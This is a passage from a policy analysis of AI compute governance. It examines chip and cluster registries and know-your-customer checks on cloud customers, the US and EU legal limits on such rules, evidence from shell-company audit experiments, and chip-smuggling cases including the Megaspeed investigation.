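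Some proposals would register the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes requiring sellers of high-end AI chips to apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, so that officials could track every chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a chain of custody, a record of who was responsible for each chip at each stage. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible for it. Random audits should be enough, according to the paper, because anyone diverting chips for a frontier training run would need so many that inspectors would probably find some missing.

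*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. Unless lawmakers exempt small buyers, the registry would include a university laboratory that buys a single H100, for roughly $31,000 at 2025 prices, as well as large companies such as Google.

### Registering every large cluster

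The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that AI far surpassing humans would cause human extinction, and has drafted a treaty to prevent its development. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

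Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Each government would send an international body a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but any transfer would need 14 days' notice and the body's approval.

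The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It would not list owners' names, though a government could hardly compile it without learning who the owners are. Tarn's provider would have to declare the hardware. The bigger problem for Tarn is that its six-month run would exceed the treaty's training limit about six times over, making it illegal without an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, among other things.

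Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 partly to spare private individuals, who rarely own $500,000 worth of AI chips. It also fits the training limits, since sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A lower figure would be harder to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find.

Chips outside these clusters would not be registered, but governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of capacity. A hobbyist who bought two H100s, for example, would not be on the register but might appear in the sales data.

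*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud providers verify customers' identities, collect documents about their planned AI projects, and log all access and usage under unique user identities. Regulators could inspect the identity records and the logs.

| Proposal | How far down it reaches | Who would probably be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Customers using as much compute as GPT-4's training, about $50 million | Owners, directors and key staff of a handful of companies, as of 2023 |
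| Microsoft | No figure | Licensed developers and data-centre operators, plus customers in sensitive uses |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | One high-end AI chip, about $31,000 for an H100 | Every buyer, including small laboratories and some individuals |
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100s, about $500,000 | Owners of clusters, including small companies and university departments but few private individuals |
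| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No minimum given for the logs | Potentially every user of a large compute provider |

### When less compute is enough

Supporters usually answer worries about scale by saying that only large organisations buy this much compute, so identification affects few individuals. This was a good argument in the case of Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme. If ten companies had crossed the threshold and each file had named 30 people, the scheme would have recorded 300 people, many of them executives whose names were already public.

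Even a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. They expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. If it doubled every 12 months, a developer whose largest training run in 2023 used an eighth as much compute as GPT-4's would reach the threshold in 2026.

The threshold may also have to come down. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a government in 2023 wanted to keep track of everyone who could train a model as good as GPT-4. The cost of doing so was then about $50 million. Three years later, ignoring changes in the price of compute, it would be:

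- at 3 times a year, $50 million ÷ 3^3 ≈ $1.9 million
- at 60 times a year, $50 million ÷ 60^3 ≈ $230

Start-ups and well-funded university groups can afford $1.9 million, and almost anyone with a credit card can afford $230. The faster rate is at the extreme end of the estimates and may not hold for three years, but even the slower rate changes who would be registered. Applied to the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, the slower rate would bring the limit below a single H100 within three years.

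Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute afterwards. Running a trained model is called inference, and many models do better when they can reason for longer or make repeated attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. None of the training thresholds the paper reviews attaches any duty to inference. (The US remote-access rule of November 2026 covers training and inference alike.)

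This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that with many of the techniques, extra compute stops helping after a certain point. Barnett adds that if dangerous results took a great deal of inference, they might be possible only on large clusters that regulators already monitored. But a regulator that started counting inference would have to look at ordinary businesses that rent chips to run models and have never trained one.

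Whether the threshold has to fall with these trends depends on the register's purpose. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced models can raise the threshold as the leading developers use more compute, which keeps the number of people identified small. But to know who could build a model above some fixed level of danger, it has to lower the threshold as training gets cheaper, and the promise that only large organisations are affected no longer holds. Egan and Heim's moving threshold could serve either aim, so someone deciding whether to support it in 2023 could not have known whether it would cover 300 people or 300,000 a few years later.

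*Computing Power* would leave small-scale compute unregulated, even though it expects such compute to become more capable. It suggests using the large, regulated clusters to build defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases before dangerous models become cheap to train. Exempting small-scale compute keeps ordinary buyers out of the register, but some dangerous models will go undetected.

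Scher and colleagues won't accept that, and they also reject monitoring consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their treaty would instead restrict research that makes training cheaper, so that the limit of 16 H100s could stay roughly where it is. Enforcing this restriction means monitoring researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose interviews and whistleblower programmes to check that those people obey the rules. Barnett describes a similar approach, in which governments track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. The list of chip owners would stay short, but governments would track thousands of people by name, many of whom had never bought a chip.

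## Objections from privacy and law

Most of the organised opposition to identity checks on cloud customers dates from early 2024, when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on its draft rule. The critics generally shared the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. They objected that providers would have to collect the details of many other people, and several argued that existing law forbade parts of the plan.

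### Checking everyone to find a few

The draft rule would have required providers to verify only foreign customers, but they would first have had to work out who was foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital-rights group, noted that a driver's licence doesn't prove that someone is a US citizen or permanent resident, because foreign visitors can get one too. Providers would therefore have had to ask for passports, green cards or possibly birth certificates. Many would have kept copies to show auditors that they had checked, so private companies would have held scans of Americans' passports. The group asked Commerce to require providers to destroy the copies promptly after each check.

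The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, data centres and similar firms, also concluded that providers would have to verify everybody to be confident that any one person was not a foreign customer, since anyone online could be one. The coalition warned that people would in effect need "a license to use the Internet".

The Center for Democracy & Technology said foreign customers would have fared worse, because providers would have kept files on them, including login records, for two years after the account was closed or last used. The group called this disproportionate because it applied to all foreign customers, however unlikely they were to misuse a server. It also expected the files to attract the kind of attackers the rule was meant to stop.

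The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) challenges the premise that better cybersecurity depends on collecting and disclosing personal information. The initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors, expected governments to demand the data once it was collected, and feared harm to civil society organisations and marginalised people around the world.

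The Center for Democracy & Technology said journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad are particularly vulnerable. For example, a reporter might rent a server to receive documents from sources, and a login record could show where the reporter was at the time. The technology trade association CCIA added that foreign governments might demand the records from local resellers, or pass similar rules to target dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. This part of the argument is a prediction, since neither group cited a case in which a cloud provider's identity file had exposed such a person.

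The weight of this objection depends on how small a customer the rule covers. The Commerce draft set no minimum, so it would have covered the reporter's server. A rule that began at 758 H100s could leave almost all dissidents alone, since few rent that many, provided data centre operators were free to ignore smaller accounts. Whether they are free to do so under the US remote-access rule of November 2026 may depend on how the bureau counts. If unrelated customers from restricted countries count together towards the 12 million TPP, a cautious operator has a reason to ask even small customers who they are.

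Some specialists thought the checks were worth having anyway. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called customer identification an important step against a pressing security risk, despite its limitations. But they advised Commerce to hold off on the AI training reports until allied countries had agreed to complementary rules.

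### The Stored Communications Act

The training reports also faced the clearest legal objection, which rests on the Stored Communications Act. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to protect the emails and other data that people leave with service providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that the Act bars providers from sharing communications except in listed circumstances, such as when the government compels them. The Act also restricts what providers may tell the government about their customers.

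Salgado and Litt (2024) argue in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that cloud providers could not have obeyed both Commerce's draft rule and the Stored Communications Act. Salgado ran Google's law enforcement and information security work for 13 years, and Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence director. The Act covers any company that offers computer storage or processing to the public, and Commerce defined a cloud provider in almost the same words. The Act forbids these companies to give customer information to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies, such as an imminent threat to life. The draft rule would have required providers to send Commerce a foreign customer's name, address and payment details within 15 days of learning about certain AI training runs.

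Commerce did not address the conflict in its draft. Its best answer would probably have been the draft's legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law lets the president require people to keep records of certain foreign transactions and report on them. Salgado and Litt argue that a general power from the 1970s doesn't override a later, more specific statute, and that Congress could have added an exception for declared emergencies but didn't. Their reading follows the usual rules for reconciling statutes. No court had to decide the point, because Commerce never finalised the draft.

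The objection doesn't apply to record-keeping, as the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts, or to developers filing their own details, which is all that New York and the EU require. But the Act covers state agencies as well as federal ones, so California's attorney general would probably have needed legal process to get customer records under SB 1047, despite the bill's wording. Egan and Heim's plan for providers to report high-risk customers would probably need an exception from Congress. Providers could instead write consent to reporting into their contracts, but a court might doubt that the consent is real when the government has made it a condition of service.

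The November 2026 rule may avoid the problem altogether, because Commerce gets information about a foreign data centre's customer checks from the chip supplier. The Act lets providers share customer records, though not the contents of communications, with private parties, and it may not cover foreign data centres at all. If the rule does avoid the problem, a statute meant to keep customer records from the government still lets the government get the information without a judge reviewing the request, and the chip supplier gets it too.

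### The limits of emergency powers

CCIA argued that Commerce also lacked the authority to run the scheme. The 1977 Act concerns transactions with a foreign element, but the draft would have made providers collect information from Americans buying from Americans. The Act also exempts information and informational materials, and Congress widened that exemption in 1994. CCIA thought the draft breached this exemption by covering services that mainly carry content, such as proxies and content delivery networks.

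The second point supports a narrower rule, since a check that applied only to rentals of large numbers of AI chips would exempt those services. The first is harder to avoid, because any check on foreigners involves some sorting of foreign customers from American ones. Commerce could have replied that asking customers where they are from is incidental to regulating the foreign ones, but that reply would be weaker if providers had to keep copies of Americans' passports for years.

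The Supreme Court has since struck down President Trump's global tariffs because they exceeded his powers under the Act, the law firm Wachtell Lipton reports. The ruling shows that the Court will enforce the Act's limits. It doesn't settle the cloud question, though, because the Act expressly mentions records and reports but not tariffs.

Congress could remove the doubt by legislating. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, a draft bill dated January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers. A new statute could also state how its reporting duties fit with the Stored Communications Act.

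### Searches without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the Commerce draft violated the amendment by making providers notify the government about customers without a court order or any suspicion of a crime. The group said investigators could already obtain the same records with a warrant or subpoena.

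American courts have been tolerant of routine reporting. The closest recent test is *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It concerned the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law requiring companies to give the Treasury each beneficial owner's name, birth date, address and identity document details. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which filed a brief against the law, objected that police could search the resulting database without a warrant or any suspicion.

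The court upheld the law. Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025), in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*, trace the reasoning to *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, a 1974 Supreme Court case that allowed the government to require banks to report large cash transactions. Like those reports, the ownership filings were limited in content and related to a problem Congress had identified. Every company that met the definition had to file, so officials could not choose whom to target. The law also allowed disclosure only to specific agencies, on specific requests and for specific reasons.

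A compute registry with a clear threshold, a short form and restricted access would closely resemble that law. But the judges relied heavily on Congress's findings about anonymous shell companies and financial crime. Congress has made no comparable findings about anonymous buyers of compute, and that difference could matter. The plaintiffs also challenged the law as a whole, so a particular company could still argue that the law was unconstitutional as applied to its own circumstances.

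Lawmakers could probably require cloud providers to keep customer files, but they would have to give providers a chance to challenge a demand to inspect them. These files are much like the guest registers that Los Angeles once required hotels to keep and show to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection power because a hotel that refused could be punished before any neutral person had reviewed the demand. The Court left the duty to keep the register in place.

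### Association and anonymity

The First Amendment protects people who join together to express a view, and sometimes it also protects their names. In 1956 Alabama sued the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation, and demanded its membership lists. The NAACP did not object to naming its officers and employees, but it refused to hand over the lists and was fined $100,000. It showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NAACP could keep the lists private.

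*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to a confidential government file. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their larger donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The rule applied to nearly all of the roughly 60,000 charities that renewed their registrations each year. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it had rarely used them for that purpose and could have requested them from any charity it suspected. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that a state that compels people to disclose their associations must have an important interest and tailor the demand narrowly to it, though it need not choose the least intrusive method available. The state's promise to keep the forms confidential was not enough to justify the requirement,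 and the promise was weak, since nearly 2,000 forms had appeared on its website.

These cases probably don't protect a company like Tarn Biologics. Its owners invested to make money, and buying a service from a cloud provider is hardly political association. Governments make companies disclose a great deal, including who owns large stakes in listed companies. The plaintiffs in the Eleventh Circuit case also raised a First Amendment claim, but the trial court did not rule on it, and the appeals court decided the case on other grounds.

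Some buyers would have a better claim. An advocacy group might train a model on its own archive, or a volunteer collective might rent chips to build a free model. If the provider had to identify the people who funded or controlled the group, its records could amount to a list of supporters. The Supreme Court also protected anonymous political writing in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a programmer who publishes a model under a pseudonym might cite that case. That argument would be a stretch, because renting a server is a step removed from publishing, and the provider could know the programmer's name without the public learning it.

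A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rarely affect such groups, but a rule covering every server would affect many of them. Even where *Bonta* doesn't strictly apply, critics can use it to ask whether officials will use the names they collect. A regulator overseeing 15 developers might consult every file, but one with files on 300,000 customers would be in much the same position as California's attorney general, whose office rarely used the donor lists it collected. Few foreign customers could bring this kind of challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

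### Europe closes its ownership registers

The European Union has gone further than the United States in testing public registers. A 2018 directive required member states to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of companies. Each entry had to show at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake. Supporters thought journalists and ordinary citizens would help expose money laundering.

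Two challenges came from Luxembourg. A businessperson identified in court as WM argued that publishing ownership information would expose the owner and their family to risks including kidnapping and extortion. A company called Sovim argued that it would breach its beneficial owner's privacy. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on both cases together, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*, and struck down public access to the information.

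The judges accepted that preventing money laundering was an important aim. But an unlimited number of people could use the registers to learn about an owner's wealth and investments, and once they had copied the data, the owner could do little to control its use. An earlier directive had opened the data only to people with a "legitimate interest". The European Commission said that phrase had proved hard to define, but the court held that this did not justify giving everyone access. It added that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering did have a legitimate interest.

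Luxembourg and the Netherlands shut their public registers almost immediately. A 2024 directive then wrote the court's distinction into law. Authorities keep full access. Reporters, researchers and campaigners whose work relates to money laundering can apply to read the registers, and so can some people about to do business with a company. A registry normally has 12 working days to decide, and access lasts three years. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt these provisions.

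A compute register could copy this arrangement, which is a middle option between a confidential registry and a public one. Outsiders could check the regulator's work without the owners' names being open to everyone. But someone would have to decide who counts as a legitimate reader, and a regulator that dislikes criticism might be slow to approve its critics.

The Luxembourg cases concerned individuals, and EU law treats companies differently. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the same court reviewed a website listing everyone who received EU farm subsidies. It struck down the publication of individuals' names and the amounts they received, but allowed it for companies. The Commission's public list of AI models with systemic risk should therefore survive a similar challenge, because it names models and the companies that make them.

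### The American register that Washington emptied

The US ownership register survived in court, but the government later withdrew its support. The original rules covered about 32 million companies. They exempted companies with more than 20 employees and $5 million in sales, so Tarn might not have had to report its founder and investor. A compute registry would instead collect information mainly from large buyers, many of which were exempt from these rules.

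In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies and owners from reporting ownership information, which left about 20,000 foreign companies still required to report, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the register, made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the data that Americans had already supplied. It plans to do this only once, so anything that reaches the database after 10 February 2027 will stay there.

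FinCEN's retreat was a policy choice, for which it cited privacy, the burden on business and the government's ability to obtain information on American companies' owners, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*. In 2025 it had also conceded that its earlier estimates of the register's value were "partially speculative" because it had not yet been able to carry out a robust quantitative analysis, Hardy and colleagues report. The government had therefore required tens of millions of companies to file before it could say how much the filings helped investigators, and nobody has measured the value of a compute registry either.

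The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *National Small Business United v. Bessent* (2026) shows that the plaintiffs asked for review in April 2026. The government filed a brief in opposition on 21 August, according to its *Certificate of Service* (2026), even though it had abandoned the reporting duty for Americans ten days earlier.

Banks must still ask a company who owns it when it opens an account, though Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN has to revise that rule as well. The Treasury gave up most of its central register but kept the records held by banks.

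New York also scaled back its ownership law. The law, signed in December 2023, would have created a public database, but an amendment of 1 March 2024 removed public access. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have kept the law applying to American companies after the federal exemption, saying it would burden New York businesses in a way federal law did not. From January 2027, the state will still require large private AI developers to name owners with stakes of at least 5 percent, a much stricter rule that covers far fewer companies.

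### The miners' survey and the right to compute

A register can also fail because the government skipped a procedural step. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency that gathers energy statistics, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners run large halls of specialised computers, so this was about as close as the US government had come to a census of private computing. The agency used an emergency procedure that let it start before the public had commented.

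The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in February, and a federal judge in Texas halted the survey within days. The judge found that the agency had probably failed to justify the emergency under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal requests for information from ten or more people or companies. The judge also accepted that handing over proprietary information could cause harm that a later ruling could not repair. In the settlement, the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to start again with a normal comment period.

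The agency could have run the same survey lawfully by taking a few more months, so the case did not establish that miners may keep their electricity use secret. It matters to compute registries mainly because their supporters often argue that AI is moving too fast for ordinary procedure, and this judge wanted evidence that a delay would do harm.

Some states have tried to make such rules harder to pass. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, lets the government restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is stricter than the one in *Bonta*.

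It is unclear whether an identity check counts as a restriction. Someone who shows a passport and gets the server has lost some privacy but can still compute. The argument that it is a restriction is stronger when a provider must turn someone away for lack of the right documents, and stronger still when a buyer needs a licence. Either way, the Act binds only governments within Montana. It can't block a federal rule, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it or make an exception.

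### What the law appears to allow

Lawmakers have the most freedom when providers hold the records. Congress could require cloud providers to identify their customers, and the Stored Communications Act would then govern when officials could see those records. An agency acting without a new statute would have a weaker legal position, especially if it collected data on Americans. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that states may require communications providers to retain the civil identity of all their users to fight crime, but it set much tighter limits on blanket retention of data about when and where people communicate. By analogy, a rule requiring Tarn's provider to keep the names of Tarn's owners would be easier to defend than one requiring it to keep two years of the engineer's logins.

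A confidential registry is probably lawful in the United States if Congress creates it, applies it uniformly and restricts who can search it. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling supports this, as does *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let New York keep a central computer file of patients who had received certain prescription drugs, noting the state's precautions against leaks. It would be best for buyers to file for themselves, as developers will in New York, because requiring providers to submit the names would again conflict with the Stored Communications Act. European law also leaves room for such a registry, since the Luxembourg ruling did not affect the authorities' own access. In both places, home addresses and identity numbers would need a stronger justification than names.

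Whether a public register is lawful depends mostly on whether it lists companies or people. Governments in Europe and the United States can publish a list of the companies that develop large models. An EU register that showed Tarn's investor to every visitor would very likely be unlawful under the Luxembourg ruling. American law has no equivalent general rule, and an investor who wanted to stay off a public list might have to show a specific danger, as the NAACP did. Tarn itself could object to the publication of its order for 1,000 H100s, which could be a trade secret. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets unless another law authorises it, so Congress would have to clearly authorise publishing the size of each order.

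## Whether identity checks catch the buyers they are aimed at

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks expect them to expose foreign hackers, front companies and buyers barred from owning American chips. Critics answer that these buyers have the strongest reason to lie about who they are and often the money to do it convincingly, so providers would mostly collect records on everyone else.

### The advisory committee's finding

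In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the president, to study how foreign attackers misuse American servers and networks. The panel concluded in its 2023 report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, that making cloud providers verify their foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

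The attackers who most worry US investigators work for foreign governments and are also the best at passing for Americans. A check that applies only to foreigners gives them another reason to pose as Americans. They can also break into the account of a customer who has already passed the check, in which case the provider's records show the victim's identity. The committee found that providers have no quick and accurate way to tell foreign customers from American ones in routine online sign-ups.

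People who briefed the committee also expected side effects. Demand for stolen identities would grow, and attackers might move to uncooperative providers abroad, beyond the reach of an American subpoena. Several pointed out that the abuser is often the customer of a foreign reseller, whom the 2021 executive order did not clearly cover. (The Commerce draft of January 2024 tried to close that gap by extending the checks to resellers' customers.)

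The committee admitted that it had little data behind this finding. Nobody showed it a rigorous study of how common the abuse is, or any data comparing cloud customers with bank customers. Many of its briefers came from companies that would have had to run the checks. Some government officials thought that standardised customer records would help them monitor threats, but at least one conceded that they had no data on whether the requirement would be useful. The finding is best read as the judgement of people who run networks and deal with attackers.

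The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reached a similar view in its comments on the Commerce draft, *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024). It expected attackers to make more use of straw subscribers, Americans who open accounts in their own names on someone else's behalf. A provider that checks their papers will find nothing wrong, because the papers are genuine. The institute warned that passing such checks could create a false sense of security, and called the checks "a mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors".

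Petty criminals might be easier to deter. Neither the committee nor the institute estimated how many attackers would give up when a provider asked for their details, so the value of the checks against less capable attackers is unknown.

### Watching what customers do

Under the Commerce draft, a provider could gain an exemption from the identity checks by running an abuse-deterrence programme, a set of security practices that Commerce had approved. The institute wanted to make this the normal route and identity checks the fallback. It asked Commerce to publish minimum standards, give providers time to set up a programme, and let them fix its faults before losing their exemption.

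Kelly, who had also signed the institute's comments, and Saade developed the idea in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* after a year of discussions with cloud providers and other experts. They note that attackers open an account, use it and abandon it before anyone can investigate. A check at sign-up covers only the moment the account is opened. Kelly and Saade propose that providers assess the risk for as long as the account is open, using AI to look for patterns that a person would miss, since an attacker's server may sit idle for long periods or behave like any other.

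Providers would then warn each other through a consortium, making it harder for an attacker who lost an account with one company to open another elsewhere. To limit how much customer data they share, Kelly and Saade suggest federated learning, in which each provider trains a shared detection model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. The consortium would begin with American providers of all sizes and later admit reputable foreign ones, then cybersecurity firms. Kelly and Saade advise against making government agencies standing members.

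Monitoring also produces false alarms, and NSTAC notes that providers have little legal protection if they cut off an innocent customer. Many providers are also wary of sharing warnings. A 2015 US law shields companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but only if they follow certain technical steps, and it offers no protection against foreign privacy law. Customers would also trade one kind of privacy for another, because a provider that asks less about who they are would pay closer attention to what they do.

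### From short server rentals to long training runs

Both critiques concern hackers who rent cheap servers for short periods. Some of the objections are much weaker when applied to a developer training a large model.

The clearest difference is money. Renting 1,000 H100s for six months, as Tarn Biologics does, takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $11 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A straw subscriber would have trouble explaining where the money came from, and an intruder could not easily run up that bill on a hijacked account without the owner noticing. Customers of this size also usually go through a sales team, so the provider's staff will have dealt with someone before the chips are switched on.

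The provider also has more time to catch a customer who needs the same chips for six months, because that customer will still be there when the provider repeats its checks or an investigator makes contact, whereas a hacker can be gone in days. Moving abroad is also less of an escape, because the US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to American chips in foreign data centres.

Identity checks can still miss a front company with genuine papers. Such a company can have a real registration, director and bank balance, so it doesn't need to forge anything. An organisation willing to spend $11 million on computing can afford to set one up. Resellers are also a weak point, because the provider may never deal with the customer who ends up using the chips.

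The institute's alternative works poorly for training runs. Providers can recognise a hacker's server by the attacks coming from it, but a barred company training a language model uses its chips in much the same way as a permitted one. Its rental is unlawful because of who benefits from it. A provider that monitors usage might notice that a customer who promised to run a finished model is training a new one, but it won't learn who owns that customer. Monitoring usage therefore can't replace identity checks for export controls, even if those checks are unreliable.

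### Evidence from the sale of shell companies

Finance has decades of experience with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and researchers have tested one part of the system directly. Shell companies have no staff or business of their own, but they can hold bank accounts and property, which makes them useful for hiding who owns something. International standards require that authorities be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up and sell shell companies asking customers for identification.

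In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask customers for proof of identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, mentioned confidentiality and asked what documents the firm needed. The researchers varied the rest of the email at random. Some consultants came from countries with little corruption, and others had profiles that suggested bribery or terrorist financing. Some offered to pay extra for secrecy, and some mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them. To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID.

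Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. Many firms never answered, so only between 8 and 9 percent of all enquiries led to an offer of an anonymous company. Someone trying to evade the rules needs only one such offer, however strict the other firms are, and would have to email about 12 firms to get it, or about 11 in the United States.

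The firms also paid little attention to warning signs. A customer whose profile suggested corruption needed 11.3 attempts, about as many as the 11.5 for a low-risk customer, though one whose profile suggested terrorism needed 18.5. Telling firms about the rules made no real difference, but offering them extra money reduced the share of enquiries that met with a demand for certified documents from 18.9 percent to 14.2 percent. A cloud provider considering an $11 million contract would have more reason to ignore warning signs than a firm selling a company for a few hundred dollars.

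Sellers were stricter in tax havens, where a customer needed about 25 attempts to find a firm that would sell an anonymous company, compared with eight in rich countries. The researchers found no such firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas. They credit regulation, since several countries that regulated these firms had near-perfect records. The United States did not license them, and only ten replies from the 1,722 firms in the study's separate American sample met the full standard. KYC rules can therefore change what sellers do, provided that someone inspects the sellers.

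New rules alone seem to achieve less. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports early results that show no improvement and possibly a decline. It quotes the president of the Financial Action Task Force, the international standard-setter, complaining that most compliance staff "make sure forms are filled in correctly but don't focus on the real risks". The same team later approached banks and other intermediaries, which also kept accepting customers with a high risk of financial crime, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

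All of these experiments share a limit that makes the checks look more effective than they are. The shell-company researchers recorded whether a firm asked for documents, but did not test whether it would have spotted a forged passport, or a genuine one belonging to someone paid to act as the owner, so a firm could score perfectly and still sell to a front.

Estimates suggest that the anti-money-laundering system as a whole stops very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Ronald Pol, who studies financial crime, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy has less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances. These figures rest on guesses about the total, because criminals hide their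 income. They also leave out crimes that the rules deterred and convictions that bank records helped secure.

Compute should be easier to police than money, because almost any business can handle criminal cash but few companies can supply 1,000 linked AI chips. A regulator could inspect all of those companies regularly. The comparison with Jersey is probably fairer than the comparison with the global total. Even so, the standard-setters for the banking system, which some supporters cite as a model, doubt that it works.

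### Chips that reached China anyway

The known AI cases involve several kinds of evasion, and identity checks affect each differently. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

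C4ADS found these chips by tracing them through procurement notices and trade data. In earlier work with the *New York Times*, it reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents. A chip seller checking its direct customer would have seen only the first company in the chain. The purchases were also small, so a register with a threshold of 758 H100s would have missed a buyer of 56 chips, even one that gave its real name.

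In other cases the seller may already have known who the customer was. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Fortune (2025). If the data centres knew who the engineers were, a KYC check would have added no new information. It could have stopped the work only if a rule had also forbidden the rental, and the rules on renting were unclear until November 2026.

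By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, according to a government statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Nobody knows how many buyers escaped notice, so these charges can't show what share of evaders the authorities catch.

### What ownership checks revealed about Megaspeed

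The most closely examined buyer is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in less than three years. The US government suspects it of diverting chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that officials disclosed no charges when they confirmed the criminal investigation in November 2026, so evasion remains unproven. The case does show that a seller can learn a lot by asking who owns a customer.

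The company began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* reports that 7Road sold it in March 2023 to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who joined the board that month and ran the business until November. Ownership then passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded only weeks earlier.

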